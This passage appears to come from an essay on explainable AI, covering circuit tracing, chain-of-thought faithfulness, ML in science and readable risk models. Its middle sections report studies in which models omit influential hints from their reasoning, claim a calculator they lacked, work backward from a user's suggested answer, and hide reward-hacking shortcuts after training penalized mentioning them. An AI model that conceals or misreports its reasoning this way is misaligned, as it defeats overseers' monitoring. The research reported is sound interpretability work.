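| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, they test the graph on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features in their place, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. An explanation invented to fit the original answer would have been unlikely to predict this change.

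### What the substitute distorts

This is also an idealized surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues explain why they chose most of its distortions, and these distortions fit Weisberg's categories fairly well. Removing weak features is close to minimalist idealization, since it is meant to leave only what makes a difference. Freezing attention is Galilean idealization, because it makes the problem solvable now and the researchers hope to remove the simplification later.

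Ameisen and colleagues also recognise that freezing attention limits what their graphs can explain. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to attend to that word. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows that it picked the option marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

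Knoks and Raleigh objected that people who simplify a network have no independent way to know what they are leaving out. Circuit tracing partly answers this objection, because a large error term shows that the substitute has missed something at a particular place, even if nobody can tell what. For example, when someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled words, so the researchers could see that they did not know why the model had refused. A LIME chart gives no comparable warning unless someone also reports how well its line fits.

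But the error terms measure only differences in the neuron blocks' outputs. The substitute could produce the right values through a different mechanism from the original's and still have a small error term. Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee *mechanistic faithfulness*, by which they mean that the substitute responds to internal changes as the original does, so they have to test for it.

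The results of those tests are mixed. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, but the differences grew with each further layer. The tests of individual stories are also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

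Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They compare the method to a microscope, which seems fair, since it shows some things well and others not at all. These results do not justify believing that researchers can now find the reason for every output.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

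Addition is a good test because most people know the method taught in school. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got this, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens.

The graph instead shows two paths. One estimates the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "ends in 5". The two paths then combine to give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, so the model never has to carry a digit.

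Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. That alone does not refute the schoolbook account, since a pupil who misread the 6 as a 9 would also get 98. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, which does not fit either account neatly. There is better evidence against the schoolbook account in how the two paths responded. The rough-size path stayed mostly intact when the last digits were suppressed, and suppressing the rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path. In the schoolbook method the tens depend on the carried 1, so the two paths should not be so independent.

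The difference would matter for predicting the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry writes 85, which is off by exactly ten. When the researchers suppressed the feature that combines the 6 and the 9, the model's answers instead spread over a range of about five.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned its method of adding through gradual adjustment of its weights, and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. On this view, the model's reply is a post hoc explanation in much the same sense as a surrogate's, because a separately learned process produced it after the answer.

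The researchers themselves made mistakes when they labelled features by looking at samples of text. For example, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the answer ends in 5". They could correct this by checking the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000. Nobody can check every possible input for a feature that seems to stand for "harmful request".

### Reasons written before the answer

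Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike the explanation of 36 + 59, this reasoning is available to the model when it answers, so it may be part of what causes the answer. Its influence varies by task. When researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, the answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do unaided. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had supplied a final answer of 4. The model wrote that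 the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

That last case can also be caught without a graph, by changing the user's suggested answer. When the researchers did this, the model's reasoning ended at the new suggestion each time, whereas it kept getting 8 for the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested. This is the same kind of test as changing the salary on a loan application, and it requires no access to the network. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another such test, which is to ask a model logically opposed questions. If it answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again with the rivers swapped, at least one of its arguments cannot fully explain its answer.

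In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical cases, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model had to choose one further question for the doctor to ask. It chose to ask about chest pain, and explained that this would help tell heart failure from a blocked artery. The graph contained features for both conditions, but those for a blocked artery received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had really compared the two diagnoses, and a doctor who saw only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt that it had.

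### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers have tested models' stated reasons by planting hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic reported such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is candid.

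Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but a reader who doesn't know a particular model's rate can't assume it matches the best one.

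These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a passage admits the hint's influence. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

People who read only the final answer learn much less. In Young's study, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in the models' reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The figures don't establish that, because answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and omit most of it, but a customer or patient is equally uninformed under either explanation.

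Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

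If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts fairly well, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the text would have concluded that the model was improving. This was a single small run, and no released model came from it. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

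The same figures also support the use of written reasoning. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten shortcuts, and few other methods would have found so many with so little effort. Some researchers therefore argue that written reasoning can be very useful for catching bad behaviour even if it is an incomplete account of how the model works. That requires the relevant steps to appear in the text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If so, even a perfectly honest transcript would omit some of the model's reasoning.

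Internal analysis may help where what a model writes has become unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading, and had penalized for mentioning those flaws. One internal feature, which represented the flaws, was active in all 100 test conversations but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. One flaw was that the grading gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so the result doesn't show that they would have found it without that knowledge.

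### What makes a mechanistic explanation good?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for explanations of this kind. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes, and make claims that experiments could refute. A LIME chart would fail at least the second and third conditions, because the line LIME fits is not part of the network.

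Ayonrinde and Jaburi base these conditions on a bold claim, that a trained network already contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, there is a fact about how well an explanation fits the model, and faithfulness is well defined. Páez takes nearly the opposite view, that no known fact about a network decides between rival surrogates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a further conjecture is true, roughly that people can understand the explanations networks contain. They call this explanatory optimism.

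Circuit tracing provides evidence for both sides. The experiments intervene on the original model, and the switch from Austin to Sacramento is hard to explain unless something in the network plays the role of "Texas". But the features come from the substitute, and they depend on its size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only narrower features that were each active on some of the prompts, and larger substitutes divided the concept more finely. If the number of features researchers choose to train determines whether "say *during*" is one feature or several, it is doubtful that the features exist independently of that choice.

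*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and compares valid explanations. It holds that good explanations compress what people observe by exploiting regularities in it. For the acronym prompt, this favours the graph with 27 points over the one with 236, although the smaller graph leaves much more unexplained. Strevens would ask whether the missing part made a difference to the output, and Potochnik would ask what the reader wanted to find out. The completeness score can't settle either question because it measures how much is missing, not how important the missing part is.

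*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to clarify its concepts. "Feature" is an obvious candidate, since Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### Can a self-report be an idealization?

Idealizations are, by definition, deliberate. Physicists decided to ignore the forces between molecules, and Ameisen and colleagues decided to freeze attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of its addition in terms of carrying is not an idealization, because nobody decided that the model should describe it that way. But the definition may give too much weight to where a description came from.

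A defender could say that how a description is used matters more than where it came from. A tourist could find the way with a subway map that a child drew from memory, as long as somebody had checked the lines and interchanges. Potochnik's conditions do not require a description's errors to be deliberate. The schoolbook account correctly predicts Haiku's answers when the numbers change, at least for sums Haiku gets right.

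The case against is that people who choose a distortion know what they have distorted. Physicists who set the attraction between molecules to zero, for example, can work out when that attraction matters. A model's self-report doesn't include this information, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Also, the schoolbook account predicts Haiku's answers only because it is a correct method of addition. It would predict a pocket calculator's answers equally well, so we learn little about Haiku from that success.

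The planted hints are a clearer case. Researchers count a hint only if adding it changed the answer, so every hint they count is a difference-maker. Reasoning that leaves out the hint omits what someone asking "why this answer?" needs to know. Strevens's account rules out this omission, whatever caused it, and so does Potochnik's for that question. Such reasoning is a rationalization in the same sense as the explanation given by the manager who blamed a lack of money.

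The penalty in Google's accident made the model more likely to leave shortcuts out of its stated reasoning. The resulting errors were neither deliberate nor random. Training had shaped them to avoid the penalty, without regard to a reader's understanding. The child's map has errors too, but it is no more likely to leave out stations that someone would prefer the tourist not to visit than any others.

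A self-report can still serve as an idealization once someone has tested it for a particular use. If a language model screened loan applications and wrote that an applicant's debts had determined its decision, the bank could check by running the application again with lower debts. It would need many such tests to learn for which applicants these statements hold. The bank would know where the description fails only from its tests, whereas physicists know where their idealizations fail because they made the simplifications themselves.

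## Can explaining a model teach us about the world?

A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, but medical researchers who train a model to predict a disease usually want to know about the disease. Many apply SHAP or saliency maps to the model, hoping to learn what causes the disease. An accurate account of the model answers the model-model question, but the researchers also need to answer the model-world question. Philosophers disagree about how much the model's opacity makes that harder.

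### Does it matter that the model is opaque?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with programs that nobody finds mysterious. A computer can work out the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product, or by multiplying 7 by the factorial of 6, which it works out the same way. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which method the computer uses, because both give 5,040. Similarly, knowing how a particular coin moved across Schelling's checkerboard doesn't improve anyone's understanding of segregation. For about twenty years after he published his model, people instead lacked evidence that residents' preferences really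 affect where they live.

A neural network is much more opaque than a factorial program, but its developers know how they trained and tested it, and they can use saliency maps to check roughly what it relies on. Sullivan thinks this is enough to "open the door" to understanding a phenomenon, and that knowing the individual weights would add little.

### Moles and faces

Her main evidence is a comparison between equally opaque networks. One classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or harmless, and its developers reported in 2017 that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so if the network relies on a visual pattern, they have good reason to think the pattern is related to the disease and can use it to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy. This holds only for some patients, because the developers trained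 the network mainly on photographs of white skin and it is unreliable on other skin.

The other network, which Wang and Kosinski published in 2018, supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces. They trained it on dating-website photographs of white Americans. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly told which was which for 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

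But as they acknowledged, the network also picked up on grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan adds that much of the existing research counts against the theory. The network is also based on the assumptions that orientation is fixed and either-or, and that openly gay people on dating sites are typical of all gay people. At most, then, the network shows that dating photographs contain clues to how people describe their orientation.

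The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. If two plants get equally little water and only the one in sunlight grows, sunlight matters, but more water might have helped both. And no one could have objected to the grooming clues without some idea of what the network was using. Boge and Mosig (*Put it to the Test*, 2025) suggest that Sullivan tacitly accepts this when she relies on saliency maps.

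### Possible causes and actual causes

A *how-possibly* explanation identifies something that could produce a phenomenon, while a *how-actually* explanation identifies what does. Schelling's model alone gives a how-possibly explanation of segregation, and the later surveys of residents' preferences helped turn it into a how-actually one. Sullivan thinks most machine learning models offer how-possibly explanations until someone supplies evidence of this sort.

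One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that uses hospital records to predict many diseases, including schizophrenia. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that, because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, knowing that a patient had the test does little to help predict who will develop the disease. If so, the network probably predicts other diseases partly from doctors' decisions to order tests. A doctor's suspicion can predict a disease very well without causing it. Researchers could use SHAP to establish correctly that the number of tests affected the network's predictions and still not know what makes people ill.

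Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim only for a weak kind of understanding, an objection that Boge and Mosig largely share. They grant that a network can give people a degree of objectual understanding by helping them see which things in a subject go together. But they think that understanding why something happens requires something close to a how-actually explanation. Not knowing how a network reaches its predictions is then an obstacle, because the predictions may be right for the wrong reasons. They also doubt that Deep Patient offers a how-possibly explanation of any disease, because being able to predict schizophrenia from patient records doesn't tell us how it could arise. This seems right, since Schelling's model at least includes a possible cause, while Deep Patient doesn't identify one.

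Sullivan later discussed a case that helps show what each side gets right. Researchers trained a very accurate network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It classified patients with asthma as low risk, but their risk was low only because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. As Sullivan observes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, the network had found a real connection in the data but misrepresented what the researchers needed to know to plan treatment. If a hospital gave asthma patients less care because of the prediction, it would remove the treatment that was protecting them. To catch the mistake, someone has to know both that the network links asthma to lower risk, which is a fact about the model, and how hospitals treat asthma, which is a fact about the world.

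### Good predictions without a mechanism

AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for Sullivan. This network, trained on about 170,000 known structures, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Plenty of evidence supports it, but Boge and Mosig point out that it provides no mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do. They quote the science writer Philip Ball, who thinks it "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". Buijsman and Durán (2024) note in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that AlphaFold 2 can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature that fold never exists without the iron-containing molecule that haemoglobin carries, which the network has no information about.

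Sullivan could reply that the uncertain link is between the network and the folding process. In her later paper she says that a model leads people to an explanation when they combine it with outside evidence, but explains nothing by itself. This protects her thesis, but "link uncertainty" then covers both doubt about whether the predictions are right and ignorance of what makes them right. Jensen (2026) separates the two in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, calling the ignorance "mechanism uncertainty". She argues that machine learning models are best seen as phenomenological models, which have good empirical support but leave open what causes the patterns they capture. A tide table compiled from old harbour records would be a simple example.

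Not knowing the mechanism can also have practical consequences. In the 1790s the British navy began giving its sailors lemons, which a trial had shown to be an effective remedy for scurvy. Boge and Mosig recount how the remedy then failed intermittently for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper weakened it, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute. Nobody could explain these failures until scientists identified vitamin C. Neural networks can fail similarly when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán describe one that imitated part of a climate model but failed once the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data.

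There is some evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned part of the physics of protein folding during training. If it did, researchers might be able to extract that physics by analysing the network, and its opacity would be an obstacle to understanding proteins after all.

### When both checks succeed

Oh and Jin argue that even if a model predicts a disease well and researchers have explained the model accurately, they still cannot conclude that the disease works as the model does. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test measures what produces the disease, so better scores can't justify that conclusion.

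The first example is a real case, reported in 2021 by DeGrave and colleagues, of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the small markers that indicate the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly identified something the networks relied on. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

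Testing elsewhere exposed that problem, but it can't expose a by-product that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the position of a patient's body might be one. Suppose that sick patients always slump during the X-ray and healthy ones never do. One network bases its output on the lungs and another on posture:

| Patient | Found in hospital records? | Output based on lungs | Output based on posture |
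|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and slumped | Yes | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy and upright | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick and upright | No | Sick | Healthy |
| Healthy and slumped | No | Healthy | Sick |

Both networks are right about every patient in the records, and testing them on a million more X-rays of the same kind would not reveal a difference. A faithful explanation would show that one of them uses posture. But it would present posture the same way it presents a cloudy lung, and only someone who already knows about lungs can tell that posture is not part of the disease. When the feature is an unfamiliar protein or a texture in a tissue sample, perhaps nobody knows whether it is part of the disease.

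If every sick patient in a dataset was imaged lying down, a network trained on it may be responding to posture rather than disease. An image of a single sick patient sitting upright would show which one drives the output. Without such an image, researchers have to add signs of disease to an image of an upright patient, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Either way, they need knowledge of the disease that neither the model nor its explanation provides. A network that relies on posture might still be useful for diagnosis, even though changing a patient's posture would not cure the disease.

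Oh and Jin's last case is a model that uses no by-products and is right about every possible input. Even this model might work differently from the disease, just as two decision trees can match the multiplying lender exactly while applying their tests in opposite orders. Suppose an illness begins with an infection and continues with a harmful immune reaction. A model could predict it perfectly by checking for the reaction first. Scientists who inferred the order of events from a faithful explanation of that model would get it backwards, while others, whose model happened to check for the infection first, would get it right by luck. Oh and Jin conclude that even the lucky scientists don't *know* how the illness works. Kvanvig, who allows that people can understand by luck, might say that they understand it, but they would have no way to tell that they had the order right.

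Scientists could try to make the model work as the disease does by building the known causes into it from the start. Oh and Jin object that the scientists would then have supplied the causal knowledge themselves. The model could still differ from the disease in any detail the scientists left unspecified.

The perfect model is less troubling for scientists who only want to know what would happen if they changed something. If its inputs are causes they can change, such as the dose of a drug, and it gives the right outcome for every change, then its "what if" answers are correct however it works inside. On the account of causation that Fleisher adopts, these answers would provide considerable understanding. But an X-ray does not cause pneumonia, so erasing a shadow from the image would not cure the patient. Even with a drug, scientists would need experiments to find out whether the model's answers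 were correct.

### What the argument leaves standing

Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation don't establish a how-actually claim, but they allow that the two can suggest possible causes worth investigating. Even a suggestion needs outside support, such as existing theory, similar findings in a system that scientists understand better, or the prospect of a test. Otherwise researchers can't distinguish a promising feature from an accident of the training data. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper, argues that when data have very many variables, many incompatible mechanisms would produce nearly the same observations. Neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is therefore enough to show that one of those mechanisms is real. The paper describes this problem as especially dangerous when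 the explanation comes from a large language model.

Oh had been more optimistic in 2024. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that scientists can gain understanding from inexact explanations if they state the limits within which the explanations hold (Oh calls this "bounded factivity") and combine the explanations with expert knowledge and empirical tests. Its main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues. Their networks detected type 2 diabetes from stained sections, and explanation methods highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. To their surprise, the most accurate network relied less on beta cells, which make insulin,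 than on nerves and two other kinds of islet cell.

The 2024 paper calls these findings "genuine contributions" to understanding how the disease develops, which goes too far by the 2026 paper's standard. The measurements support a claim about the tissue, not only about the network. But a tissue section shows the pancreas at one moment, so it can't establish whether nearby fat harms the islets or whether diabetes changes both. Nerves help predict diabetes, but that doesn't mean they matter more than beta cells in causing it. Both papers require evidence from outside the model, so they conflict less than their titles suggest, though the 2026 paper is stricter about what scientists can claim before they have that evidence.

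### What people want explanations for

Whether this gap matters depends on what someone hopes to achieve. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In Mayr's example, the proximate cause of a warbler flying south on a particular day is the arrival of cold air, and the ultimate cause is that it would find no food in winter. Similarly, people who use explanation methods have the *proximate* aim of explaining something about a model, while their *ultimate* aim varies with the setting.

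Boge thinks the ultimate aim in medicine is to save lives by getting patients to accept the most reliable methods. He cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot with a 2 per cent risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. An explanation that persuaded them to choose the robot would, on average, prevent 13 deaths in every 100 operations, but a false and reassuring explanation might persuade them just as well. In law, the ultimate aim is to establish who is responsible. If an explanation shows an employer that a hiring program ranked a woman last because she is Black, the employer can no longer plead ignorance.

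Scientists ultimately want to understand the phenomenon, and Boge describes two ways to do so through explanation methods. Scientists may learn a new approach to their subject by seeing how the model solves the problem. Or they may identify the variables it relies on and build a separate theoretical model that makes the same predictions and also explains them. Physicists have begun to do the second by looking for known physical quantities that reproduce a network's decisions. Scientists can also learn something from the predictions alone, as Sullivan says, but Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this gives a weaker understanding.

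### From explanation to experiment

Boge and Mosig propose that scientists use the output of an explanation method to form a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis with evidence the model never used. In a good test, the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results.

Two of their examples, both about images of tumours, don't fully meet this standard. In one, researchers stained tissue to check whether the regions highlighted by a network contained cancer. They did, which confirmed what the network was detecting but revealed nothing new about cancer. In the other, the highlighted regions fitted what biologists already believed about a type of tumour, so the explanation gave no new prediction to test.

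The example they consider successful comes from drug research. Some compounds act on one protein and others on two, and chemists want to know why. Feldmann and Bajorath had found that a model trained to recognise dual-target compounds for one pair of proteins usually did no better than guessing on another pair. Any structural cause therefore had to be specific to the pair. With Philipps, they then trained random forests on particular pairs and used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered most to the output.

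For some compounds, the highlighted atoms formed a complete caffeine structure. A few single-target compounds also contained caffeine, and the models wrongly classified almost all of them as dual-target. This was further evidence that the models relied on caffeine. It also suggested a hypothesis about chemistry, that caffeine inside a larger molecule helps the molecule act on both proteins, the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of different caffeine-based compounds that did act on both.

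Boge and Mosig use a measure of *explanatory power* to say why such a result counts. For a hypothesis *H* and new evidence *E*, with *P* as probability given what is already known, it is

(*P*(*H* | *E*) − *P*(*H* | not *E*)) / (*P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*)).

The measure runs from −1, when *H* perfectly explains the absence of *E*, to 1, when it perfectly explains *E*. Suppose chemists think it equally likely that caffeine matters and that the pattern is an accident of the original sample. They expect a new set of caffeine compounds to hit both proteins with probability 0.9 if caffeine matters, and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the new compounds hit both, the probability that caffeine matters rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If they don't, it falls to 0.1. As an explanation of the new compounds hitting both proteins, the caffeine hypothesis therefore scores 0.8 and the accident hypothesis −0.8. Running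 SHAP again on the original compounds wouldn't help, because both hypotheses predict that it will highlight caffeine again, so both would score 0.

The real evidence was weaker than in this calculation. It came from a literature search rather than an experiment, and finding nothing would hardly have refuted the hypothesis. Boge and Mosig say that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left, but the compounds in the 2008 study also shared structures other than caffeine. The models' mistakes matter too, because if some compounds contain caffeine but act on only one of the proteins, the rest of the molecule must contribute something. Boge and Mosig propose altering the caffeine part of a compound to see whether it still acts on both proteins or, more realistically, comparing a large and varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a group that doesn't.

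## Should important decisions rest on simple models, tested black boxes or explained ones?

Chemists can spend years finding out whether caffeine really matters, but a hospital, lender or court has to choose a prediction system before it knows everything about how the system behaves. It can insist on a model simple enough to read, accept an opaque model that has done well in trials, or use post hoc explanations to monitor an opaque model. The choice depends largely on how much less accurate a readable model would be and on what people would do with an explanation.

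### Rules that fit on a card

Rudin wants institutions to use models that people can read directly. Her best-known example is a substitute for COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrests:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
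4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false alarms. Nobody wrote the rules by hand. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list that minimizes

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most without trying them, and it found the best one in under a minute.

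COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who cannot see the calculation may never learn that a mistake affected the result. COMPAS and the short list both ignore how serious the current charge is, but anyone who reads the short list can see that it does. Judges who use COMPAS are supposed to allow for the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

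Readable models can also give degrees of risk. Rudin describes a points system in which a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for being under 25. Two points mean a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. A 45-year-old with the same record loses a point for age, which leaves a score of zero and a risk of 26.9 per cent.

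The accuracy figures for lending are more detailed. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data for a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several kinds of model on these data:

| Model | Correct predictions of who would default | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
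| Random forest | 69.7% | No |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | No |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | No |
| Single decision tree with seven endpoints | about 72% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | Yes |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | Yes |

Most of these results varied by about two points from one test to another, so their ranking means little. But the opaque models clearly had no advantage. An additive model also won one of the competition's prizes, although the organisers had not expected a readable model to be possible.

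### Why many models do equally well

Suppose 72 of every 100 applicants with a certain record repay their loans, and nothing in the applications distinguishes them from the other 28. No model can do better than predicting repayment for all 100, so a network with a million weights will be right no more often than a one-line rule. Such outcomes are noisy, meaning the available information doesn't determine them.

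Rudin and colleagues argue that noise is one reason why a dataset often has many different models of nearly equal accuracy (the Rashomon effect). They picture all possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together and the good ones forming a region. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the region can hold four separate balls of radius δ, it must contain at least four simple models, because each ball contains at least one.

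The argument assumes that the region is large and that simple models come close to complex ones. Both assumptions are plausible for loan and criminal records, which contain a few dozen meaningful entries and are used to predict an uncertain future. They are much less plausible for photographs. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language, where there is little noise. Whether a picture shows a chair doesn't depend on chance, so a better model can keep reducing its errors.

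She learned the value of readable models while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But engineers who could read the models noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

### Where simple models fall behind

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tables of data, if "simple" includes more than straight lines. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a person's risk can fall with age and then level off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of such models, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

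Additive models do worse when features matter in combination, as they do for the lender who multiplies income by credit record. Modellers can add terms for pairs of features, and *BAM* (Koike, 2026) shows that the benefit varies. In predicting bicycle rentals, a linear model had a typical error of 142, an additive model 100, and an additive model with pairs 49. On a diabetes dataset, the additive model with pairs scored 0.831, barely better than the linear model's 0.825, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

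Each pair needs a two-dimensional chart, however, and Koike finds that the charts from standard methods are so irregular that a practitioner can't meaningfully check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's own model uses only 15 charts, each with a single smooth hill or valley. Its error on the bicycle data was 66, lower than the plain additive model's but higher than that of the version with irregular charts. Calling a whole class of models "interpretable" can therefore hide a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

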